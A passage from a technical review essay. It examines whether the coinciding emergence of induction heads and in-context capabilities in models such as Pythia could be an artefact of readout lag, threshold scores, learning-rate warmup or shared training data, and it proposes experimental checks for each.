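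He and colleagues therefore separate two stages. Information is available once a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, can recover it from the hidden state without using the model's readout. Information is expressed once the model's readout gives the correct answer a higher logit than a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the correct answer is "are" and the wrong one is "is".

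The two stages can happen at different times because the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on only one direction in the space of hidden states. The model prefers "are" when h · (w(are) − w(is)) is positive. If plural and singular subjects differ along another direction, a probe can learn to use that direction, but the difference won't affect the model's choice until the hidden states or the readout rows change.

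To see what the readout contributes, He and colleagues used readout swaps, in which they decoded the hidden states of one checkpoint with the readout of another. Because the hidden states stay fixed, any change in the predictions comes from the readout. In Pythia-1B, the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 favours "is" under that checkpoint's own readout and "are" under the final one.

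A late readout could make a circuit and a capability seem to emerge together when they didn't. Suppose a model encodes three kinds of information at steps 300, 600 and 900, but its readout can't express any of them before step 1,000. All three abilities would first appear in output-based scores at step 1,000, and a circuit that formed then would seem to have produced them. The readout can also affect the circuit's score. Prefix matching depends only on attention, but researchers usually test whether a head copies by passing its output through the readout. A change in the readout could therefore raise the circuit and capability scores together while the head stays the same.

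If a better readout lowers the loss equally at positions 50 and 500, the token-loss difference stays the same. But a readout change that helps mainly with the kinds of token that context makes predictable can still distort it.

### How far the readout lags

The Pythia readout changes most between step 512 and about step 1,600, a period in which researchers report that many circuits form. This period runs from 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, or about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, and overlaps the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The readout changed most in this period in 20 of He and colleagues' 21 decompositions of Pythia models, so the result does not depend much on how they decomposed it. The result is least secure for Pythia-6.9B, where it held in only 222 of 400 resamplings of the components.

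The gap between availability and expression is clearest in subject–verb agreement. The simplest test uses 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", and the probe is always tested on nouns that were not in its training examples. The table gives results for tasks on which a probe of the untrained model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The column for other readouts shows the accuracy of the best alternative from the intermediate checkpoints.

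| Model and task | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Model's outputs, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model's outputs, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement with more varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
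| Pythia-6.9B, "himself" or "herself" and similar | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

By step 512, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects using Pythia-6.9B's hidden states, but the model's outputs were at chance. Dating the ability from the outputs would therefore place it too late, though it is unclear by how much, because the outputs had already improved at step 1,000, the next public checkpoint. The delay did not appear on the pronoun task, where the probe and the outputs improved together.

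If the readout alone had held the outputs back, a later readout should have recovered the answer from the step-512 hidden states, but the best of the intermediate readouts was still at chance. The hidden states had to change before those readouts could use them. The output score measured when the model began to express subject number in its outputs, which depended on both the hidden states and the readout.

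Readout swaps on ordinary text are better evidence that the readout itself lags. He et al. tested Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The step-1,000 readout lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. But the lag was small in English, which made up about 97% of Pythia's training data and only 2.3% of the test text. In English, even the best alternative readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73 nats.

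The gain in the "keys" example is fragile too. Across all 320 agreement prompts, decoding the step-1,000 states with the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible before decoding, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain depended on the final readout's orientation, so it is weak evidence that the final readout had simply learned to express more.

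He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed affects when information reaches the outputs. They trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, and a fourth changed the warmup instead. Components of the readout reached their peak strength at a median of step 128 with a quarter of the normal learning rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate.

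A faster readout also narrowed the early gap between a probe and the outputs in predicting how common the next token would be. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 nats below the slowest run's. Comparing early checkpoints would have suggested large differences in ability, but by the end all the losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

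This experiment intervened on the readout during training, but it had only one run per condition, and each run stopped at 10 billion tokens. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models and about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing the readout's learning rate also changed the hidden states, because all the layers learn together. The agreement results come from choosing between two words, which is much easier than producing the right one. On one set of agreement prompts with relative clauses, the final Pythia-6.9B checkpoint preferred the correct verb to the alternative 75% of the time but never made it the most likely next token.

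### All-or-nothing scores

Ordinary accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't rise until the correct token becomes the most probable one. If the correct token's probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to 30% while another token stays at 35%, the loss on the correct token falls by about 9.6 nats, but accuracy remains at zero.

Aoyama and colleagues compared four scores on repeated random tokens in a model with 125 million parameters. Two measured individual heads, by prefix matching and by how much a head's output directly promotes the correct token. The other two measured the whole model, by the correct token's average rank among all possible tokens and by accuracy. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest. A correct token could move from rank 50,257, the last in the model's vocabulary, to rank 2 without affecting accuracy. Part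 of the apparent delay between the circuit and the capability therefore came from the choice of score. A researcher who had only the head scores and accuracy might take the order as evidence that the circuit caused the capability.

The effect is stronger when an answer has several tokens and all must be right. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A gradual improvement can then look like a late jump, and the jump may coincide with the formation of a circuit that played no special part in the improvement.

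Barez and colleagues trace this criticism to Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that many reported sudden abilities were products of such scores. Barez and colleagues accept it in only some cases, because sharp transitions also occur in continuous scores, in losses on individual examples and in internal representations.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained on addition and differed only in their random seed. Their exact-match scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly. The study then replaced exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model's predictions change. The clusters remained, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them. This result concerns differences between runs, though, and doesn't establish that any one run improved suddenly.

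### Checks that separate these cases

The easiest check is to plot several scores for the same task. If only accuracy jumps, while the correct token's loss and rank improve steadily, the threshold probably created the jump. If all the scores jump together, the threshold doesn't explain the jump, but the readout still could, because all the scores depend on the readout.

Researchers can test for a readout effect by running a probe at each checkpoint, provided that they also run it on the untrained model. A network with random weights still carries information about its input from one layer to the next, and a probe may be able to use it. He et al. found this on a task where the model must identify who receives an object. For "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the answer is "Jane". A probe reached 92% accuracy in Pythia-6.9B before any training, so its high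 accuracy at step 512 is little evidence that the model had learned the task. On comparisons of two numbers, the untrained baseline was 86 to 89%, and the probe could learn roughly how large each number is from its token, without the model comparing them.

A large gain over the baseline shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information, which the model may not use. He and colleagues recommend reporting the outputs, the probe with its baseline, and readout swaps on the same examples. If the probe improves well before the outputs and swapping in a later readout closes the gap, the readout is delaying the capability score. If no other readout closes it, as with subject number at step 512, the hidden states are probably still changing in ways that matter.

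Neither check removes the overlap between copying and the token-loss difference. To remove it, Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. They counted a token as predictable by copying if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. Such tokens made up 31.7% of their training data. In a model that had learned to copy normally (their main experiment suppresses copying during training), the token-loss difference jumped when they used all texts but not when they excluded these tokens. This is strong evidence that the jump mostly reflects copying.

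The exclusion rule is itself biased, because it drops the tokens that copying gets right but keeps those it gets wrong, such as the first "Mrs Potter". Wrong matches are probably more common at position 500 than at position 50, so when induction heads form, they could lower the filtered score and hide a simultaneous gain in some other kind of in-context learning. A stricter test would keep only positions where the current token has not occurred before, which leaves an induction head no exact match to copy from. The test would still have to account for near matches, since a model can treat "National" with and without a leading space as almost the same token. When Şahin and colleagues also counted pairs of similar tokens as copyable, the copyable share rose from 31.7% to 52.5%.

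## Could the learning-rate schedule set the timing of both changes?

Even a sound capability score can rise as a circuit forms simply because both depend on how fast the whole network is learning. The learning rate helps set that speed, and developers usually decide in advance how it will change during training (the learning-rate schedule).

Most schedules begin with warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. The rise is usually linear, so with W warmup steps, the rate at step t is t/W of the peak. Warmup is useful because optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients (the slopes of the loss with respect to that weight), and that estimate is unreliable at first. According to a textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), warmup typically takes 1 to 5% of the steps when developers train a language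 model from scratch.

After the peak, the learning rate may fall gradually along a cosine curve for the rest of training. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. The textbook describes this schedule as the new standard for large models.

The same learning rate normally applies to every weight, so the schedule speeds up or slows down changes in all components at the same time. When the rate is a tenth of its peak, each update moves the weights in every head and layer about a tenth as far.

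### The summed learning rate as a clock

In a simple model, each component forms once the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reaches a threshold, which differs between components. If a component would form at step s with the learning rate held at its peak, R, from the start, its threshold is R × s.

During linear warmup, the summed rate after t steps is the area of a triangle, about R × t²/(2W). By the end of warmup it is R × W/2, half of what the same number of steps at the peak would have given, and from then on it grows by R per step. Setting the sum equal to R × s gives the step at which the component forms:

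- t = √(2Ws) if s is at most W/2, so that the component forms during warmup
- t = s + W/2 if s is larger, so that it forms afterwards

The Pythia models have 1,430 warmup steps. Two components that would form at steps 100 and 400 under a constant learning rate form at about steps 535 and 1,070 with this warmup, so the ratio of the later step to the earlier one falls from four to two. For any two components that form during warmup, this ratio shrinks to its square root.

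But the number of steps between them grows, from 300 to 535. In this model, warmup never brings two changes closer together in steps. It makes them look closer on a logarithmic axis, and it can also move them into a stretch of training with sparser checkpoints:

| Formation step at a constant rate | Public Pythia checkpoints on either side | Formation step with warmup | Public Pythia checkpoints on either side |
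|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 and 128 | 535 | 512 and 1,000 |
| 400 | 256 and 512 | 1,070 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| 900 | 512 and 1,000 | 1,615 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

With warmup, every component that would otherwise have formed between about steps 350 and 1,285 forms between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Researchers who relied on the public checkpoints would date them all to the same interval.

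### What the simple clock leaves out

The model doesn't account for how adaptive optimisers work. Adam divides a weight's average recent gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so the update depends more on how consistently the gradients have the same sign than on how large they are. Two components can therefore move different distances for the same summed learning rate.

The effect of the learning rate also depends on the size of the weights. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the loss follows the learning rate divided by the norm of the weight matrices, a measure of their overall size. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with several learning-rate schedules, adjusting the norms so that this ratio matched a reference run's at every step. After warmup, the losses differed from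 the reference run's by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Changing only the starting weights or the data order produced larger differences, of 0.011 and 0.016 respectively.

This result supports the idea of a shared clock but suggests that the raw learning rate is not quite the right measure of it. Each matrix has its own norm, so the same learning rate can change one head proportionally more than another. The agreement was also looser without normalisation inside the attention layers. Two runs with nearly the same loss could still form a circuit at different times, and comparing their losses would not reveal this.

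The model also assumes that only the accumulated rate matters. If two components could each form only once the current rate exceeded 90% of its peak, both might form soon after step 1,287 in Pythia, however different they were. The simple clock cannot produce such a real coincidence in steps. Too high a rate can also make training unstable, so a higher rate may prevent a circuit from forming instead of speeding it up.

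### The end of warmup in Pythia

Pythia's warmup ends 1% of the way through training, at about step 1,430 (3 billion tokens). In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained small Pythia models with the original settings and found that induction heads formed at about steps 1,400 to 1,500. The readout changes fastest from step 512 to about step 1,600, a period that also includes the end of warmup. If a capability appeared around step 1,430, either the induction heads or the learning-rate schedule could therefore explain it.

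The coincidence is less exact than those dates suggest, because estimates for Pythia vary. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which uses batch size and context length, puts the start of the rise in prefix matching at about step 400. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* dates the heads in a larger Pythia model to about 6 billion tokens, or roughly step 2,900. Some overlap is also likely even if the schedule has no influence, because warmup usually ends 1 to 5% of the way through training, and Olsson and colleagues' transition came perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through in large models.

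Olsson and colleagues reported that their window did not appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights). The evidence is good for weight decay. The team reduced it in the small models at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, and the loss curves of all the models deviate slightly at exactly that step, but the transition was over by then.

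The case against warmup is weaker. According to the paper's appendix, the small models' warmup ended at 1.5 billion tokens, within the range of about 1 to 3 billion where their transition occurred. The two largest models had another scheduled change, an increase in the number of tokens per step at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion.

In one of their small training runs, He and colleagues halved warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps and changed nothing else. The median component of the readout still reached its peak strength at step 64, as in the normal run.

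This result does not rule out even the simple clock. For a component that forms early in warmup, halving W shrinks √(2Ws) by a factor of √2, so a peak at step 64 should move to about step 45. The neighbouring checkpoints were at steps 32 and 64, too far apart to show such a shift reliably. The formula also fits the runs in which He and colleagues changed the readout's own learning rate. Each fourfold increase halved the formation step, as the formula predicts.

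The halved-warmup run by He and colleagues tested the readout, not induction heads. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) measured when induction appeared under different schedules, but in a modified architecture that lets a single attention layer perform it. With the modification at a strong setting and the usual learning rate, the model learned almost nothing, and its training loss fell only from 9.04 to 9.01 in 3,000 steps. Adding warmup that ended at the same rate did not help. With the rate divided by nine, two of three runs learned induction, reaching 50% accuracy at steps 1,350 and 1,750. The third had not reached 50% by step 6,000, although its loss was still falling.

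Under the simple clock, a ninefold lower learning rate would delay induction ninefold, but here it made induction possible. A network that cannot learn at all lacks both the circuit and the capability, and lowering the rate can allow both to form. Finding both in the lower-rate runs and neither in the higher-rate runs would therefore not show that the circuit produced the capability. We can also infer little from this result about Pythia, which trained stably with its standard architecture.

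Experiments that left the schedule unchanged provide better evidence that it is not the only influence on timing. Chen and colleagues kept Pythia's hyperparameters, data sequence and random seeds, and changed only how the model used the training examples that most affected induction heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form earlier, and ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models had the same schedule as their deeper ones but never went through the transition. The schedule may still affect the timing.

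### A warmup that closed a gap

An experiment on another kind of language model shows that learning-rate warmup can make two separate changes appear together. In *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026) trained a 170-million-parameter model to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. They tested it on gaps between two known tokens, such as the gap in "the … of".

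One test measured whether the model preferred tokens that occur in that gap in real text, such as "end", to equally common tokens that don't. Two other tests measured whether the model knew how frequent the possible tokens were, by having it pick the most frequent one or rank them in pairs. The team dated each ability to the first checkpoint where its score had risen by 90% of its maximum gain.

They then repeated the training with 384 steps of warmup. Each step covered 409,600 tokens, so warmup lasted for about 157 million tokens. If the original rate was constant, the simple clock predicts that every ability should appear half that distance later, or about 79 million tokens. The dates below are in millions of training tokens:

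| Ability | Original schedule, mean of three runs | With warmup, one run | Simple clock's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring tokens that occur in the gap | 116.3 | 186.8 | 195 |
| Picking the most frequent token | 234.3 | 191.7 | 313 |
| Ranking pairs by frequency | 247.4 | 255.6 | 326 |

The clock roughly predicts when the first ability appears, but not when the other two do. Warmup delayed the first ability by about 70 million tokens, hardly moved the third, and apparently made the second appear earlier. The gap between the first two shrank from 118 million tokens to 4.9 million, or from about 288 training steps to 12. Someone who saw only the warmup run might have concluded that the first two abilities shared a mechanism.

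The delay in the first ability is probably real, because its dates in the three original runs ranged only from 113.0 to 122.9 million tokens. The second ability's earlier date is less certain, because its original dates ranged from 211.4 to 255.6 million tokens and only one run used warmup. The 90% criterion could also contribute to the earlier date, since a score that peaks at a lower level can reach 90% of its gain sooner. Because both changes were in abilities, rather than one in a circuit and one in an ability, the experiment shows that a schedule can create this kind of coincidence but not that it did so for induction heads.

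### Decay and better data

Developers often lower the learning rate late in training, at about the time they switch from general web text to a smaller, curated collection with more mathematics and code. If a circuit and an improvement in arithmetic both appear during this phase, called mid-training, either the new data or the falling rate could have caused each of them. The new data gives the model more examples of arithmetic. The lower rate reduces the noise that individual batches add to the weights, which can improve many scores at once.

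The effects of the data schedule and the learning-rate schedule also depend on each other. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied the two separately in more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. The runs differed in whether all the mathematical text came at the end or came earlier, mixed with web text.

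Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. According to the study, data that arrives when the rate is already low changes the weights too little. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, the best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics arrived and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining steps.

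When the training data and the learning rate change together, the rise in accuracy that follows may not divide into a separate share for each. In an invented example, four runs continue from the same checkpoint. Arithmetic accuracy reaches 20% with the old data and a constant rate, 24% with the old data and a falling rate, 30% with the new data and a constant rate, and 45% with the new data and a falling rate. The new data adds 10 percentage points at a constant rate but 21 at a falling one, and the falling rate adds 4 points with the old data but 15 with the new. No single figure therefore describes what either change contributed to the total rise of 25 points.

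The same four runs would also help test whether a circuit caused the rise in accuracy. If the circuit formed fully with the new data at a constant learning rate, but accuracy reached 45% only when the learning rate also fell, the circuit's formation could not explain the whole rise. If the circuit formed only when both changes were present, it would remain a possible cause, but so would anything else that needed both. The study of data schedules measured losses, not circuits, so its results don't show which pattern is more common.

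### Varying the schedule alone

The decisive test of whether the schedule sets the timing is to train several models that differ only in their schedules, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and record when the circuit and the capability appear in each. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) used warmups of different lengths followed by a constant rate. Because these schedules don't depend on when training ends, one run can provide results for many training lengths. The study measured validation loss, but researchers could score checkpoints from similar runs for the circuit and the capability.

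The checkpoints need to be close together to detect a shift in timing. If timing depends only on the cumulative learning rate, halving Pythia's warmup would make an induction head that forms at step 1,450 form at about step 1,090 instead. Both steps fall between the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, but checkpoints every 100 steps would distinguish them. Several random seeds would also be needed to show that a shift is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

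If neither date moves by more than that variation, the schedule is unlikely to have set them. If the circuit forms later but the capability appears at the same time as before, the circuit's formation did not start the capability, provided that the circuit score is sensitive enough. If the circuit forms earlier and the capability's timing doesn't change, that is weaker evidence against a causal link, because the capability may also depend on something else that had not yet developed.

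If changing the schedule moves both dates together, the result is ambiguous. Suppose that two unrelated components would form at steps 1,000 and 1,050 under a constant rate. By the simple clock, they form at steps 1,250 and 1,300 with 500 steps of warmup, and at steps 1,500 and 1,550 with 1,000 steps. The longer warmup delays both by 250 steps, just as it would if one had caused the other. A shared shift is therefore equally consistent with a chain, in which the schedule affects the circuit and the circuit affects the capability, and a fork, in which the schedule affects each separately.

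Changing the learning rate for the circuit's weights could help to tell a fork from a chain. He and colleagues changed the readout's learning rate, and researchers could do the same for the heads that become induction heads, leaving every other weight on the normal schedule. Slowing those heads should delay the circuit in either case, but it should delay the capability only in a chain. This test assumes that the heads have no other role in the capability and that delaying them doesn't change how the rest of the network learns.

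## Could the training data or their order set the timing of both changes?

Models that share a learning-rate schedule often share their training text as well, and may even read it in the same order. The text can create misleading evidence for a causal link in three ways:

- A particular batch or stretch of text could trigger both the circuit and the capability.
- A property of the whole corpus, such as how often phrases repeat, could reward both, so that the model learns them at about the same time.
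- Many models could read the same text in the same order and so reproduce a single coincidence, which would then look like many independent ones.

### A stretch of text that triggers both

Suppose a few hundred consecutive batches contain an unusually large amount of XML, a data format that constantly repeats its labels. Copying and any other way of exploiting repetition would suddenly lower the loss more than before. An induction head and a separate mechanism could then both form during that stretch, even if neither depends on the other.

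Shuffling makes such stretches unlikely when batches are large. If 5% of all sequences are highly repetitive, a shuffled batch of 1,024 sequences (the size in Pythia) contains about 51 of them, give or take seven. A batch of 16 contains 0.8 on average, and 44% of batches that size contain none. A trigger is therefore more plausible in models trained with small batches, or where developers change the mixture of text partway through training.

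In the small Pythia models that Chen and colleagues retrained, the examples that most promoted induction heads were highly repetitive, and most were XML or LaTeX, a typesetting language. But the heads developed steadily as the models trained on more text, rather than from a few such examples. The influential examples mainly changed how fast the heads developed.

Olsson and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that a fixed place in the data triggers the transition. They modified some two-layer models to make induction easier, and those models went through the transition earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained on the same examples in the same order. If a single stretch of data were the trigger, both kinds of model should have gone through the transition at the same point, unless the modified models could respond to an earlier stretch that the ordinary ones could not yet use.

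### Repetition as a shared cause

Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size, context length (how many tokens the model reads at once) and repetition separately. They trained their main models, which had two layers and 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English web text. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. They used the point where the first two segments meet to mark when induction heads emerge, and the slope of the second segment to measure how quickly the heads strengthen.

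In the batch-size experiment, the context stayed at 1,024 tokens and the batch ranged from 4 to 512 sequences. Larger batches made the heads emerge after fewer updates but had no consistent effect on the slope. In the context experiment, the batch stayed at 16 and the context ranged from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Longer contexts made the heads emerge after fewer updates and strengthen faster, and models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed none.

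Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so the team isolated the effect of repetition by selecting natural passages. They varied the share of passages with at least one repeated pair from 30% to 100% across training sets, and kept batch size and context length fixed. The heads strengthened faster with more repetition and did not form at 30%. The effect on the emergence point was not significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but with only seven runs, a correlation of that size leaves open the possibility that repetition also makes the heads start forming earlier.

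A second experiment used 60 models and partly artificial text to control repetition more precisely. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already occurred in the context, and reliability was how often the token after such a repeat was the same as before. Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The fitted boundary was

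reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. If half of all tokens are repeats, 20% is enough.

This boundary does not apply directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text, frequency averaged 17% and reliability 7%, far below the boundary, yet models with a 64-token context formed induction heads when trained on this text. Natural passages vary widely in how repetitive they are, and the most repetitive ones may matter more than the average.

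Repetition is present throughout training, so it doesn't by itself determine when a change happens, but it affects the timing by changing how fast the model learns. In more repetitive text, an induction head lowers the loss more, and so does a simpler mechanism that raises the probability of every word that has already appeared. A more repetitive corpus could therefore speed up both the formation of a circuit and an unrelated gain in in-context learning.

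This possibility weakens one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. They found that when they changed the training examples to strengthen induction heads, in-context learning also improved, and that the reverse held too. They regard this as causal evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning. But repetitive examples favor every mechanism that uses repetition, so the improvement may not have come through the heads.

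### A law for when induction heads emerge

From 35 models, Aoyama and colleagues derived an equation for the number of updates, U, before induction heads emerge. B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before emergence by about 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35%. But each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens before emergence rises by 55% and 30% respectively.

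A triggering stretch of text can't easily explain this pattern. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 512 multiplies the predicted number of tokens by about 21. If the models were trained on the text in the same order, a trigger should have taken effect after the same number of tokens in each. If the order differed between models, the timing should have varied without tracking batch size.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but that figure overstates how well the equation predicts. For each model, both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million between models. The counts would therefore correlate to some extent even if the equation gave every model the same number of updates. When the team fitted the equation to 80% of the models and used it to predict the rest, it explained between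 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

The team also trained six combinations of batch size and context length with three random seeds each. The runs with different seeds agreed closely, and their standard deviations were between 2% and 16%. The table compares their averages with the equation's values:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates by the equation | Updates observed |
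|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The prediction is furthest off at the longest context, where going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by 35% but cut it by only about 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts also make the right earlier token harder to find, which could eventually delay the heads' formation, but they have not tested this explanation.

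For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch, the calculation is

U ≈ 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 updates,

or about 0.8 billion tokens. This isn't an independent prediction, because six Pythia models were among the 35 behind the equation.

The prefix-matching score starts to rise at update 390, when the heads are still weak. This update falls between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, is the first at which the rise has had several hundred updates to develop. Other researchers have dated induction heads and several other circuits in Pythia to between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. That range is compatible with a rise starting at update 390 because it marks when the heads have become strong enough to recognise.

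### The same settings date the capability

Aoyama and colleagues fitted equations of the same form to their three other scores on repeated random tokens, one for individual heads and two for the whole model's predictions. Batch size and context length were significant predictors of all four. With the coefficients to four decimal places, which move the Pythia figure for prefix matching from 390 to about 410, the equations give these starting points:

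| Score | Pythia (batch 1,024, context 2,048) | Small updates (batch 16, context 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token's average rank | 320 | 12,400 |
| Prefix matching | 410 | 16,000 |
| Head's direct promotion of the correct token | 430 | 19,100 |
| Accuracy | 450 | 83,500 |

In Pythia, all four scores start to rise between the same two public checkpoints. With small updates, accuracy starts to rise about five times later than prefix matching, so whether the circuit and the capability seem to appear together depends partly on the batch size and context length. Much of the extra delay probably comes from accuracy's all-or-nothing threshold, because the average rank starts to improve slightly before prefix matching in both columns. That lead is too uncertain to show that the predictions improved first.

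The equations fit both a chain, in which the settings affect the predictions through the heads, and a fork, in which the settings affect the heads and the predictions separately. A chain is much more likely for these scores because copying repeated tokens is so close to what an induction head does. For broader capabilities, such as few-shot accuracy, a shared dependence on batch size and context length would be weak evidence of a causal link.

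### One coincidence in many models

Olsson and colleagues trained their models on the same examples in the same order, except in the experiments that changed the dataset. The small models used an early version of a mixture of web text, books and code, the full-scale models used an improved version, and another set of small models used only books. Together, the 34 models therefore used three streams of text. Early in training, they also had nearly the same number of tokens per update and the same context length of 8,192 tokens.

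The original Pythia models were likewise trained on the same data in the same order at every size, with the same batch size, context length and warmup. This makes Pythia useful for studying the effect of size. But the six models Aoyama and colleagues use for their equation all have the same batch size (B) and context length (C), which tests the equation at only one combination of the two.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives a sense of how much information is lost. Suppose we measure the gap between the circuit's date and the capability's date in m runs, and shared conditions give the gaps of any two runs a correlation of r. For estimating the average gap, the runs are worth

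m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent runs. With r = 0.9, six models are worth about 1.1, and 34 models are also worth about 1.1. Nobody has measured r for induction heads and in-context learning, so these numbers are only an illustration. If the shared conditions matter this much, adding more model sizes hardly helps.

Agreement across sizes helps rule out model size as an explanation for the timing. In Aoyama and colleagues' fuller equation, the exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model 100 times larger could therefore need from about 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. Model size seems to matter less than batch size or context length, but the data don't rule out an effect.

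### Retraining Pythia with reshuffled text

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a better set of replications, with 45 new Pythia runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They use the original corpus, code and hyperparameters, but each has new starting weights and a new data shuffle. Because the code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, the runs differ in the contents of the sequences as well as their order. At 160 million parameters, the release also includes three runs that change only the data shuffle and three that change only the starting weights.

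The timing was mostly stable across sizes and seeds, with models beginning to answer better than chance at about step 1,000. The accuracy tests covered steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 but nothing in between, so they could not have detected differences of a few hundred steps. Seven probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech and topic, also began to improve at about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

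Van der Wal and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each run into phases according to summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The first change of phase came at these steps:

| Parameters | Average step | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 700 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 600 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 0 |
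| 410 million | 18,000 | 22,600 |

The standard deviation of zero means only that the change appeared at the same checkpoint in every run. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the exact timing could still have differed between runs. The figures for the largest size exclude two runs that had loss spikes and unusually low final accuracy. Even without them, the timing at that size varied greatly.

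The study did not score induction heads, although it notes that step 1,000 is close to where Olsson and colleagues' window begins. Its results make it unlikely that one batch triggers the general improvement around that step, because a new shuffle would have moved or broken up that batch. The results don't rule out repetition or the training settings as a shared cause, since every run has the same corpus, batch size, context length and warmup.

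Between steps 100 and 1,000 of the same runs, the models began to learn gender agreement and also shifted suddenly towards predicting male words. The data were reshuffled, so their order is unlikely to explain why the two changes coincided. But if the corpus mentions men more often than women, that could explain the shift towards male words even if learning gender agreement had no effect on it.

Stable timing across runs also makes it hard to test whether a circuit and a capability tend to appear earlier or later together. Van der Wal and colleagues note this problem for the training phases they describe and suggest that interventions during training may be necessary.

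### Tests of the data

Four tests can help to exclude the data as an explanation. Each works only for some of the three confounds:

| Test | Informative result | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffle the text | Both changes keep their dates | A triggering stretch, and a coincidence that many models share only because they share an order |
| Change the corpus or its repetition | Both changes keep their dates | The property that differs between the corpora, as the cause of the timing |
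| Compare text just seen with text not yet seen | The capability rises equally on both | A triggering stretch that raises the score only through memorisation |
| Remove the suspect stretch, or replay it earlier | Both changes keep their dates | That stretch as the trigger |

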